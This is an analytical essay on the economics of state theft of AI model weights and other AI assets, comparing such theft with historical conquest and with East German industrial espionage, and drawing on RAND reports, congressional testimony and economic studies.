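# What a State Gains by Stealing AI Model Weights and Other Digital Assets

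## What can be stolen from an AI company and how a thief's gain is counted

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped prepare. The resulting model is a set of computer files, and anyone who obtains a copy and has suitable chips can run it without having paid for its development.

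Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in such files. Former American officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). But stealing the files isn't always a good investment, because theft costs money, can fail and can bring punishment, and the thief could often have obtained something nearly as good lawfully.

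### How a model becomes a file

To train a model, developers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then filter out harmful content and duplicates. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight.

In the first stage, pre-training, a computer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model, for instance, predicts the next piece of a text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, people rate the model's answers or a program checks whether its mathematics or code is right, and the algorithm adjusts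 the weights again to favour the good answers. This stage takes less computing power but a lot of human labour.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which hold whatever the network has learned. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it is cheap compared with training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for at least 15 trillion tokens of answers, or more than 11 trillion words. These figures are old, and newer models use far more computing power per question, but the large gap between training and inference costs still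 matters for a thief, who can run a stolen model without paying to train it.

RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, so the weights would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Some developers give their weights away. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model like this one can run it on a local or rented machine, and the developer can do little to monitor how they use it. Most leading American developers instead keep their best models' weights on their own servers and let customers query the models over the internet.

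A thief who copies a closed model ends up in roughly the same position as someone who has downloaded an open one. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, pointed out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), that the company can no longer monitor how the model is used and that further training can remove the developer's restraints. The thief still needs chips for inference, some machine-learning skill and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights partly reveal. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That seems right for a spy agency with a few hundred users, but less clearly so for a state that wants to run the model across its whole economy, which takes a large number of chips.

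### What a state might take

Model weights are the most compact asset to steal, since they immediately give the thief a working capability. But the thief gets only one model, which becomes outdated.

Algorithmic insights stay useful for longer than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its 2024 study, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. In data on language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people rate a model's answers. A thief who learned of this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model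 it trained from then on. An insight is little use to a state that lacks the chips, data and engineers to train models with it, though that state might sell it to one that has them.

Some insights can be conveyed in conversation. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, allegedly to capture talk about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The charge is not a conviction, and it does not by itself show that a foreign state was involved.

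Source code overlaps with insights, because a training method usually exists both as an idea and as a program. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes it harder to steal than an idea but more useful once stolen. Code can also expose a company's defences. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the company's product. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) treats theft of code, chips and expertise together. This category also includes internal documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft involving more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. *A New Counterintelligence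 Map for the AI Age*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, adds that Ding had been secretly building a business in China.

Training data is probably the weakest reason to break in. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND observed, and a foreign state can do the same. The exceptions are the parts that took human work, such as careful filtering and expert ratings.

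A rival can obtain a model's answers without a break-in by sending it questions in bulk, then train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six Chinese companies have done this on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Lohn considers it uncertain whether American law treats distillation as economic espionage.

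Unlike the assets above, a chip is a physical object, and two people can't both use all of it at once. Feith lists ways China might get around American controls: buying chips, renting them remotely, smuggling them, stealing the technology behind them or building its own. The value of the other stolen assets also depends on chips, since a thief can't use weights or insights without them.

A thief could also steal a list of the software flaws that an AI company has found with its models. Lohn describes a backlog of thousands of new ones, which an intelligence service might want more than the model that found them.

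### Which states, and how strong an attacker

Most of the public discussion is American and is nearly always about China. The agency mentioned most often is the Ministry of State Security, which oversees the country's intelligence and secret police apparatus. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, names two others that run espionage operations, the Ministry of Public Security and the intelligence department of the People's Liberation Army. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, which is evidence of concern about the models but not of a plan to steal them.

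Russia's foreign intelligence service is the other potential thief usually named. Nevo attributes the SolarWinds operation to a group the service sponsors. The operation began in 2019 and opened hidden access to 18,000 organisations, of which the attackers singled out more than 200. The US director of national intelligence also counts North Korea and Iran among US cyber adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US* (2026). These states differ greatly in what they could do with a stolen model.

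RAND grades attackers by the operations they can mount, on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. Each budget given here is the upper limit for one operation. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and it also includes insiders, who have much less money but already have access. OC4 is a hundred specialists working for a year with $10 million and the backing of a state, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations annually. OC5 is a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion, which even the most capable states reserve for a handful of priorities. Because the classes describe operations, one state can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. A matching scale of protection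 runs from SL1 to SL5.

### The sum a thief has to do

Whether a theft is worth attempting depends on five quantities:

Net gain = p × V − C − q × R

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, meaning that the thief comes away with the asset.

V, the counterfactual value, is what the asset adds beyond the best alternative the thief could have had without stealing. That alternative may be a model the thief builds itself, a paid subscription or a free open-weight model. V depends on how far the alternative trails the stolen model in time (the capability gap), whether the thief has the skills, equipment and organisation to turn the asset into working capability (absorption), and what the thief wants to use it for. When Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete, Nevo answered that this matters for economic competition between countries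 but hardly at all if the thief wants to do something terrible with the model.

C is the cost of the operation, which can be low for a state. RAND notes that states build tools and infrastructure and reuse them many times, so the marginal cost of one more attack is far below the full cost of the capability. But the best teams are scarce. If a state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, C should include what the same team would have gained from another target.

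The last two terms are q, the chance that someone identifies the thief, and R, the penalty that follows, such as sanctions, tighter export controls or retaliation in kind. A theft can succeed even if the thief is identified, so q is not the chance of failure. The SolarWinds attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, and investigators later traced the operation to them. R counts only penalties that fall on the state. A prison sentence for a recruited engineer does little harm to the government behind the recruitment, though it may make the next recruit harder to find.

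In a hypothetical case, a company has spent $1 billion on a model that a foreign state could put to uses worth $500 million. The state could get $440 million of that value from a free open-weight model, so V is $60 million. The operation costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of success. The state has a 50% chance of being identified, which would bring a penalty equivalent to $40 million.

0.3 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −12

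The state loses $12 million on average by trying to steal a model worth $500 million to it. With these costs and odds, V, the stolen model's value above that of the best free model, would have to exceed $100 million for the attempt to be profitable on average. If the best free model were much worse, worth only $100 million to the state, V would rise to $400 million and the expected gain would be $90 million, even though the target model, the thief and the company's security were unchanged.

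China may have been in roughly the first case for several years. Lohn judges that its motives for stealing AI were limited until recently and are still mixed. Chinese developers have sought wide adoption with free models that are good enough for many uses. The government blocks American AI services and has reason to fear that foreign models might carry hidden triggers. China therefore had a decent alternative, and stolen models were partly unwelcome, so V in the formula was small. Lohn thinks this is changing, mainly because the leading models now give an advantage in cyber operations and because the public cannot try some of them.

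Nobody outside the intelligence services knows p or q for a real operation, and the services may not know them well either. The formula also assumes that the state is indifferent to risk, but a government that fears a military surprise might accept a poor average return. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantity an argument is about than for calculating a figure.

### Building cost, owner's loss and thief's gain

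The sum in the invented case left out the $1 billion building cost. That figure measures past spending, though people often use building cost as a stand-in for what a thief would gain. Nevo reasons partly this way in saying that access to the weights bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars. This is fair if the thief would otherwise have spent that money on the same thing. Building cost then sets a ceiling on V, since nobody should pay more to steal a thing than to make it equally fast. The ceiling is what it would cost the thief to build the asset at the time of the theft, which changes over time. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, a $200 million training run costs about $50 million sixteen months later at unchanged chip prices. If a state can't get the chips at any price, this ceiling doesn't apply, and V may be well above anything the developer spent.

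The owner's loss differs from the thief's gain. A company whose weights leak still has its own copy, but it loses money if the thief takes its customers and loses its lead if rivals learn how it got there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish. If a foreign agency quietly uses the model to translate intercepted messages, the company may lose nothing. If the thief publishes the weights, the company could lose far more than the thief gains. When the thief also aims to hurt the owner, the damage that serves that aim belongs in V. Lohn, for example, thinks theft would serve China both by lifting its own industry and by undercutting American markets and influence. Harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack run with a stolen model, is an external loss that does not appear in the company's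 accounts.

Feith's testimony shows how easily the owner's loss and the thief's gain can be confused. Feith quotes a former NSA director's description of Chinese cyber theft as "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", then lists two things as now at risk: American investors' returns on hundreds of billions of dollars, and strategic capabilities that could prove decisive. The owners might lose the returns, while a thief might gain the capabilities. "Transfer" suggests that one side receives what the other gives up, which is true of a stolen chip but not necessarily of a copied file.

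## When seizing another country's wealth pays

For most of history, a state that wanted another country's wealth had to take the land, factories and people that produced it. Political scientists disagree about whether this still pays in a modern economy. Many of their arguments about what a conqueror can and can't extract depend on features of conquest that copying a file doesn't share.

### The quagmire view and Liberman's answer

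By the 1980s the usual view, called the quagmire view, was that conquering an advanced country no longer paid. It held that nationalism had made people unwilling to work for a foreign ruler. Some would take up arms, and the conqueror would have to pay for troops and police to suppress them. Others would strike, sabotage machinery or work slowly, which would leave less to take. So many scholars accepted this view that few examined the economic gains from conquest in detail.

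The political scientist Peter Liberman attacked this view in an article, *The Spoils of Conquest* (Liberman 1993), and then in a book, *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996). He argues that people can dislike their occupiers without putting up expensive resistance, because a sufficiently ruthless occupier can keep resistance low by punishing it harshly. Rich countries have more to take, and modern societies may even be easier to coerce than older ones. Few people in them grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Good transport and communications help it punish resistance quickly, and cameras, microphones and databanks are at least as useful to secret police as to dissidents.

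By Liberman's definition, conquest pays when the conqueror extracts more from a territory than it spends on controlling it. He leaves out the cost of the war, sanctions and retaliation by other states, and any strategic value of the land.

Liberman measures a conquest's success by its cumulativity, the rate at which the conqueror can use captured resources compared with its own. If a government devotes 40% of its own country's output to a war and extracts 20% of a conquered country's output, cumulativity is 50%. Liberman's overall estimate is also about 50%, which makes an unwilling vassal worth about half as much economically as a committed ally that mobilises its economy as fully as the conqueror does. On this estimate, a state that conquers an economy as large as its own increases its resources for war by about half.

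The evidence comes from five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland under France and Belgium in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, Western Europe under the Nazis, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Conquest did not pay much in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and Liberman attributes both failures to a lack of ruthlessness.

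### What Germany extracted from occupied Europe

After the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged the French government 400 million francs a day for "occupation costs", far more than the occupation cost. The Bank of France credited the money to a German account, and the Germans spent it on French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by about half. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) report in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that these payments took 19.5% of French GDP in 1940, when the occupation covered only part of the year, about 37% in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. Germany left French officials to raise the money. They considered collaboration a lesser evil than violent seizure, and their cooperation kept Germany's costs low.

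Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. They attribute such differences among the more advanced economies to politics, which fits Liberman's claim that extraction depends largely on how the occupier behaves. People hid some of what they produced, including about 20–25% of farm output in the Netherlands, but Scherner and White judge that this did not greatly impede the occupiers.

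Across its whole empire, Nazi Germany did much worse than Liberman's estimate of half. *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe*, a column on the economics of the war, puts the combined size of the occupied economies at roughly twice Germany's, but they supplied less than 30% of German war spending. So each Germany-sized portion of occupied Europe supplied at most 15% of the spending, against at least 70% from Germany itself, which makes cumulativity about a fifth. Liberman's estimate is for industrial societies, whereas this average includes Poland and the occupied parts of the Soviet Union, where productivity was lower and the fighting continuous. Both figures can therefore be right, but a conqueror shouldn't expect half from every territory it captures.

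Even a good rate of extraction doesn't account for the reactions from other states that ruined most of these conquerors. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, Japan's expansion led to war with the United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led other states to form NATO and start a costly arms race. Liberman gives these examples himself and concludes that most attempts at expansion are "dangerous and unprofitable". Because his profits exclude these reactions, Alex Danchev attributed them to "the accountant's sleight of hand" in his review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996). That seems a little harsh, because Liberman is open about the exclusion and has a reason for it. If occupation itself is profitable, then only the danger of war and retaliation deters a would-be conqueror.

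### Brooks's objections to the evidence

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, gives the fullest reply to Liberman. Brooks agrees that scholars had no right to assume that modern populations always resist. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, likewise notes that modern studies offer little support for the quagmire view. But Brooks thinks Liberman's sample is biased because it contains only countries that a conqueror tried to exploit. It includes France in 1940 but not Britain, which held out. A population that won't sacrifice much to repel an invader is probably also easier to subdue afterwards. Brooks suspects that if Germany had managed to occupy Britain, British determination to resist would have made the occupation expensive.

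Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, is his weakest. Brooks cites a RAND study that put the cost of the empire at up to 3% of Soviet gross national product in 1980, with 64% of that going to Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. The Soviets had taken a lot from East Germany just after the war, but very little from the other countries.

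Liberman answers that the allies spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, so Moscow still gained overall. Brooks isn't sure that military spending belongs in a purely economic account, and doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops would have been loyal in a war. Liberman also points out that Moscow had to intervene on a large scale in Eastern Europe only three times, which suggests that control cost Moscow little. Brooks replies that people may have stayed quiet because so many Soviet troops were already there. Brooks has the stronger argument, at least in that Liberman doesn't show that Moscow made a profit. As he concedes, though, Eastern Europe lagged too far behind the West to prove much about conquering a highly advanced economy.

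### What a conqueror fails to capture

Brooks mainly argues that four changes in production since the Second World War have lowered the gains from conquest, or the need for it, even if the conquered population doesn't resist.

Companies have spread production across many countries, so an invader that would once have captured a whole car industry might now get only a transmission factory, while other countries make the engines, body panels and suspension. The factory is still worth something, but the conqueror has to make or buy the missing parts, and foreign customers will look for a safer supplier. Alliances between companies have also dispersed technology, so a conqueror may capture only part of a given technology. Brooks cites a study of information technology and biotechnology which found that the average number of new alliances rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in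 1984–87.

Foreign investment has also made conquest less necessary. Brooks observes that the United States could easily conquer Canada but has no reason to. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were already subsidiaries of American ones.

The shift to knowledge-based economies matters most for the comparison with stolen models. Most earlier writers expected skilled workers to withhold their effort out of nationalism, which Brooks dismisses as the quagmire view again. Stephen Van Evera, another scholar of war, argued instead that an occupier would have to ban the computers, photocopiers and foreign publications that a modern economy needs in order to police a conquered population. Brooks thinks Liberman answered this too, by showing that information technology also helps the police. Brooks's own reasons would hold even if no worker resisted.

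A conqueror can ship grain and machinery home, but when a country's wealth consists mostly of what its people know, it can move only a few key individuals, as the Soviets did with German scientists after 1945. Even captured machines may be of little use without the workers who know how to run them. Some of the most skilled people will also flee, though Brooks gives this little weight because an invader that strikes quickly can close the borders.

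The conqueror also loses inventions that the conquered country would otherwise have made. New ideas need investors who will take risks, and investors stay away if they expect the conqueror to confiscate their returns. The conqueror can't easily convince them it won't, since no voters or institutions in the conquered country constrain it. It could fund the research itself, but it would then have less money to spend at home.

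Supervision also reduces what an occupier gains. The occupier has to check that people are working and that what they make is useful to it. A supervisor can easily see whether a labourer is digging, but often can't tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. So the occupier has to monitor knowledge workers more closely, which tends to reduce innovation. The loss grows over the years as missed inventions accumulate.

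Brooks doesn't consider any one of these arguments decisive. He relies on their combined weight and admits that there are too few cases for a strong test. The argument is plausible, but it is mostly deduction, and nobody has tried to conquer a country like present-day Germany or Japan.

### Why states rarely seize even oil

An argument about knowledge doesn't easily explain why powerful states rarely invade for oil. Oil can't flee or become less inventive, as skilled people can, and a conqueror can sell it anywhere. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) explains this rarity by two opposite effects of the conqueror's own productivity. A more productive state needs fewer people and less equipment to conquer a given territory, but it gives up more domestic output for each soldier and machine it diverts to conquest.

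The kind of innovation a country invests in determines which effect is larger. Military innovation makes conquest cheaper, while civilian innovation makes leaving people and capital in the civilian economy more attractive. Since at least 1950, investment has gone mostly into civilian innovation, so conquest should have become less profitable as productivity rose.

Coe and Markowitz test this on the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. They use the costs of comparable wars to estimate bounds on the profit from seizing the reserves, both for the United States and for Iraq, whose productivity is far lower. They find both effects, but on balance higher productivity reduces the profit, by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states. Gartzke similarly concludes that developed states would usually rather buy resources than seize them, because occupation uses a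 lot of expensive labour to obtain fairly cheap goods.

On this account, it isn't surprising that Iraq was the country that invaded Kuwait in 1990. But even Iraq didn't capture all of Kuwait's wealth. Brooks writes that Iraqi forces ransacked the computers in Kuwait City and found that the cash in the bank accounts had already been transferred abroad electronically.

### Copying a model instead of conquering a country

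The quagmire view barely applies to a stolen model. A thief with a copy of the weights doesn't need the company's staff to keep working, so it has no reason to coerce them and they can't resist by striking. The nearest equivalent of sabotage would be a hidden flaw that the developer had trained into the model before the theft.

In the cases Liberman studied, only ruthless occupiers did well, and those held back by moral scruples or foreign opinion did badly. A state doesn't need to be ruthless in this way to run a copied model, so more kinds of state could gain from theft than from occupation.

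Selection bias is also less of a problem than it was for the evidence on conquest. The determination that kept Germany out of Britain would probably have made Britain hard to exploit as well. But a company's security makes a model hard to steal without affecting how well the weights work once stolen.

Liberman's measure, cumulativity, is a poor guide to what a stolen model is worth. A stolen model scores higher on it than any vassal, because the copy is as capable as the original. On the same chips, the thief can use it at close to the full rate, compared with about half for an occupied country. But while Germany could run a French steelworks alongside its own and get steel from both, a state that already has a good model gains little from a second one of the same quality, since it could run more copies of the first. Cumulativity can therefore be near 100% while V, the value that the theft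 adds beyond the best alternative, is near zero.

Conquest also deprived France of the steel that Germany gained. Because the owner of a stolen model keeps the original, theft changes the balance between two states less than conquest does. This is a drawback for a state that mainly wants to weaken a rival, but it may be an advantage for one that wants the technology, since the company's researchers can keep using investors' money to develop more models worth stealing. By Brooks's account, many of those later models would never be developed under occupation. Theft also preserves the export markets and foreign business partners that the thief might lose in a war. If thefts became routine, though, investors might doubt that they would get their money back, and theft would then do some of the same damage as conquest.

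The largest difference is that training a model puts part of the knowledge in a file, whereas Brooks's argument about knowledge-based economies assumes that it stays in people's heads. A thief can use that part without help from anyone who built the model. The thief still needs some engineers who know how to run a large model, but this is a smaller problem than Brooks's problem of machines without trained operators. Much of the knowledge of how to build the next model remains with the researchers, except for what they have written down in code and documents. Past espionage, including East Germany's, is the best guide to how far documents can replace people.

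Several of Brooks's other obstacles remain. The thief captures a model without the organisation that improves it, much as a conqueror misses future inventions. Each time the company produces a better model, the thief has to steal again or learn to build its own. Weights, like the transmission factory, are also one part of a longer chain, since they are useless without chips to run them. But a model is easier to capture whole than the technologies Brooks had in mind, because a single company usually holds the complete weights, so the thief doesn't have to rob several partners in different countries.

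Lawful access is another obstacle, and it may be the most important one. American companies got what they wanted from Canada without an army, and most people who want a good model can buy a subscription or download an open-weight model. Brooks's reasoning implies little appetite for theft where such access is good enough, but much more where a government won't let its people use the foreign service, as in China, or where the developer keeps its best model from the public.

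The opportunity costs that Coe and Markowitz describe apply to theft as well, since skilled hackers could be doing other work. But even an operation at the top of RAND's scale costs far less than a war, so high productivity gives a rich state much less reason to abstain. Civilian progress could also make theft cheaper, even as it makes the hackers' time more valuable. Most civilian innovation does little for an invading army, but AI that helps programmers write ordinary software can also help attackers find flaws in it.

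Any comparison between conquest and theft has to account for the costs Liberman left out. He estimated roughly the value of what a conqueror seizes (V) minus the cost of controlling the territory, leaving out most of the cost of the operation (C) and all of the cost of retaliation (R). A thief avoids the largest costs of conquest because it has no war to fight and no territory to hold, but it still has to subtract the cost of its own operation and of any sanctions or other retaliation.

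## What stolen technology has been worth to states

East Germany left unusually good evidence of how much a state can do with stolen documents without the people who wrote them. For two decades its spies sent home scientific and technical information in bulk, and their catalogue of it survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) use the catalogue to estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

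Many scholars who study weapons and cyber espionage think thieves usually gain much less from what they steal. The disagreement is mostly about what happens after the theft, when engineers try to make the stolen technology work.

### The Stasi's catalogue

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and also ran its foreign espionage. Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied increasingly on spying to get around the embargo. An earlier draft of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes how this spying worked. Most informants in the West were engineers or other employees with science degrees, often in middle-ranking jobs. East German companies submitted wish lists. The optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena worked so closely with the Stasi that the service had a branch office on its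 premises.

Stasi evaluators entered each item's date and source, along with a few keywords, in a database, then passed the item to companies or research institutes that might use it. The database lists 189,725 scientific and technical items from 2,968 informants. The median informant delivered four items, while the most productive, a source at the East German embassy in Washington code-named Froebel, delivered 5,344.

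To connect the items to the economy, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. An item with the keywords "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both electronics and chemicals. This placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. Nearly a fifth of the catalogue, including an item on military medicine, fitted no sector. About two thirds of the placed items concerned computers and electronics.

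### From documents to productivity

The study measures the benefit by total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of capital and labour. If two factories have the same machines and the same number of workers but one makes 20% more, its TFP is 20% higher. Nobody can observe TFP directly, so economists infer it from a production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

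Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and α is the weight of capital in production. A is TFP, the part of output that capital and labour don't explain. Better technology raises it, but so do better management and fewer shortages of parts.

Glitz and Meyersson then asked whether a sector that received more stolen information went on to narrow its gap with West Germany. In simplified form, their equation is:

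Change in ln(A_West ÷ A_East) = ρ × (items ÷ East German output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(A_West ÷ A_East) + sector effects + period effects + error

The left side of the equation is the change over three years, and the items are those that arrived in the three years before that. The patent gap stands in for the two countries' own research, because no consistent research figures exist for each sector. The θ term accounts for the tendency of sectors that are far behind to catch up even without spying. Sector effects control for steady trends within an industry, and period effects control for shocks to the whole economy. The coefficient ρ is negative if spying helped.

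A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in the flow of information was about 1.4 items per million euros of output. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, has publicised a published estimate that such an increase narrowed the productivity gap between West and East Germany by 7.3 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. This means the ratio of West to East German productivity ended up about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

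The figure of 13.3% comes from a simulation that sets the flow of stolen information to zero in every sector and period. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain, with East German productivity about 15% higher, relative to West Germany's, than it would have been without the spying. Both are percentages of a low base. ITIF (2020), working from a draft, reported that West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany. If so, East Germany reached about 28% of the West German level with spying and would have reached about 24% without it.

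### Would the gap have narrowed anyway?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. If it sent spies into industries that the government was about to build up, the estimated gains from spying would include gains from investment. The estimate would be too low if the Stasi sent spies into industries that were about to fall behind, or if the most inventive West German industries both pulled ahead and had more to steal.

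Glitz and Meyersson deal with this by using changes in the flow of information that the planners didn't choose. One method uses only informants who were already active in 1970 and assumes they kept reporting on the same subjects in the same proportions. The other uses informants who stopped reporting, many of them probably because they had retired or lost their jobs. In the 2017 draft, both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate.

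They also ran a placebo test on 18 other developed countries. Stolen information that only East Germany received shouldn't have helped countries like Italy or Japan catch up with West Germany, and they found no general sign that it did. The draft also reports results for each Germany separately. East German productivity grew faster after a large inflow of information, while West German productivity hardly changed. West German companies seem to have lost little, probably because they seldom competed with East German ones for the same customers.

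These checks make it fairly likely that the spying helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain. With only 16 sectors, a few unusual industries can change the estimate a lot. Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix includes some weaker results. When they use output per worker instead of TFP, an effect as large as their main estimate would appear about one time in eight even if spying did nothing. When they use one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the method based on departing informants gives an estimate with the opposite sign. That result is weak evidence, because departures predict the flow of information poorly in that version.

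The headline figure has also changed considerably between versions. The June 2017 draft estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, and another version, summarised in the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, gave 9.5%. People still quote these older figures. The published figure is the one to use, but relying on its decimal place would be unwise.

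### A few items did most of the work

From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded items by usefulness. Of the graded items, 2.8% got the top grade, "very valuable", and about two thirds got the middle one. In the draft's estimates, an extra top-rated item narrowed the productivity gap more than 70 times as much as an extra item of average effect. Items in the middle grade and the grade just below the top had no detectable effect. Items with a low grade did seem to help, so the evaluators weren't always right. The published paper still concludes that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains.

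The number of files a thief takes is therefore a poor measure of what the thief has gained. An informant with four good documents could have been worth more than one with a thousand mediocre ones. Someone also has to recognise the good ones, which is harder when more than 15,000 items arrive in a year, as they did in 1988.

Spying also helped more in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the draft, an item had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the second-largest gap, and it had no clear effect in the quarter with the largest. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers who were nearly as advanced as their West German counterparts were better able to use what they received. Returns to ordinary research, by contrast, tend to be higher in industries that are further behind.

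The paper's explanation is plausible, but its appendix shows that the gaps were smallest in utilities, petroleum, mining and food, which aren't the sectors most people would expect to be near the frontier. Electronics had one of the larger gaps. The sectors with small gaps also received few items for their size. Mining got about 0.2 items per million euros of output in a three-year period, while electronics got more than five. So the pattern could partly reflect diminishing returns, if the first good item in an industry is worth more than the hundredth.

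East Germany's very large spying effort in electronics, a fast-moving field, kept its industry from falling much further behind West Germany's, but the gap still widened. In the draft's figures, West German productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

### What the spying cost East Germany

Stolen technology partly replaced East Germany's own research. In the draft, sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow was associated with a fall of about half the average patenting rate. Some of this fall may reflect a change in what engineers worked on rather than less work, since a company can hardly patent a design it has copied. Even so, the draft's simulations suggest that without the theft, East Germany would have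 done more research of its own and achieved about a quarter of the productivity gain anyway.

Meyersson said, in an article quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade on the Stasi's files, goes further and considers the programme ultimately a failure, because the secrecy spying requires conflicted with the openness science needs. Macrakis nevertheless welcomed the economists' study and said it had put numbers on conclusions already reached from the files, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017).

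The estimated return on the spending is very high, but the cost figures are too rough for it to be taken literally. The American Economic Association puts the benefit at roughly €10 billion a year. ITIF's 2020 note, again working from a draft, compares a benefit of €5.8 billion with a programme cost of €11 million, a return of more than 500 to 1. The cost figures come from the last head of East German foreign intelligence, who told a parliamentary committee that the service's annual operational budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget also covered political spying, so it overstates the cost of stealing technology. But it probably leaves out salaries and buildings, and it certainly leaves out what companies spent on turning documents into products.

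The benefit is uncertain as well. The Stasi's own estimate for the late 1980s was a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year, though the service had an incentive to look useful. The draft's estimate for 1988 was several times higher, at about 7.3 billion West German marks. Using the Stasi's figure and treating the two currencies as equal lowers the return to about 50 to 1. That would still be excellent, and it is hard to find reasonable assumptions under which the spying itself cost more than it brought in. But this is an average return, so another million marks spent on spying might have earned much less, especially if a few items accounted for most of the benefit.

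### Why stolen designs often disappoint

Absorption, the work of turning something stolen into a working capability, can be extremely hard, as with a jet engine, or trivial. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a manager at an American sprinkler company's plant in China who gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. The competitor only had to read it to undercut the company.

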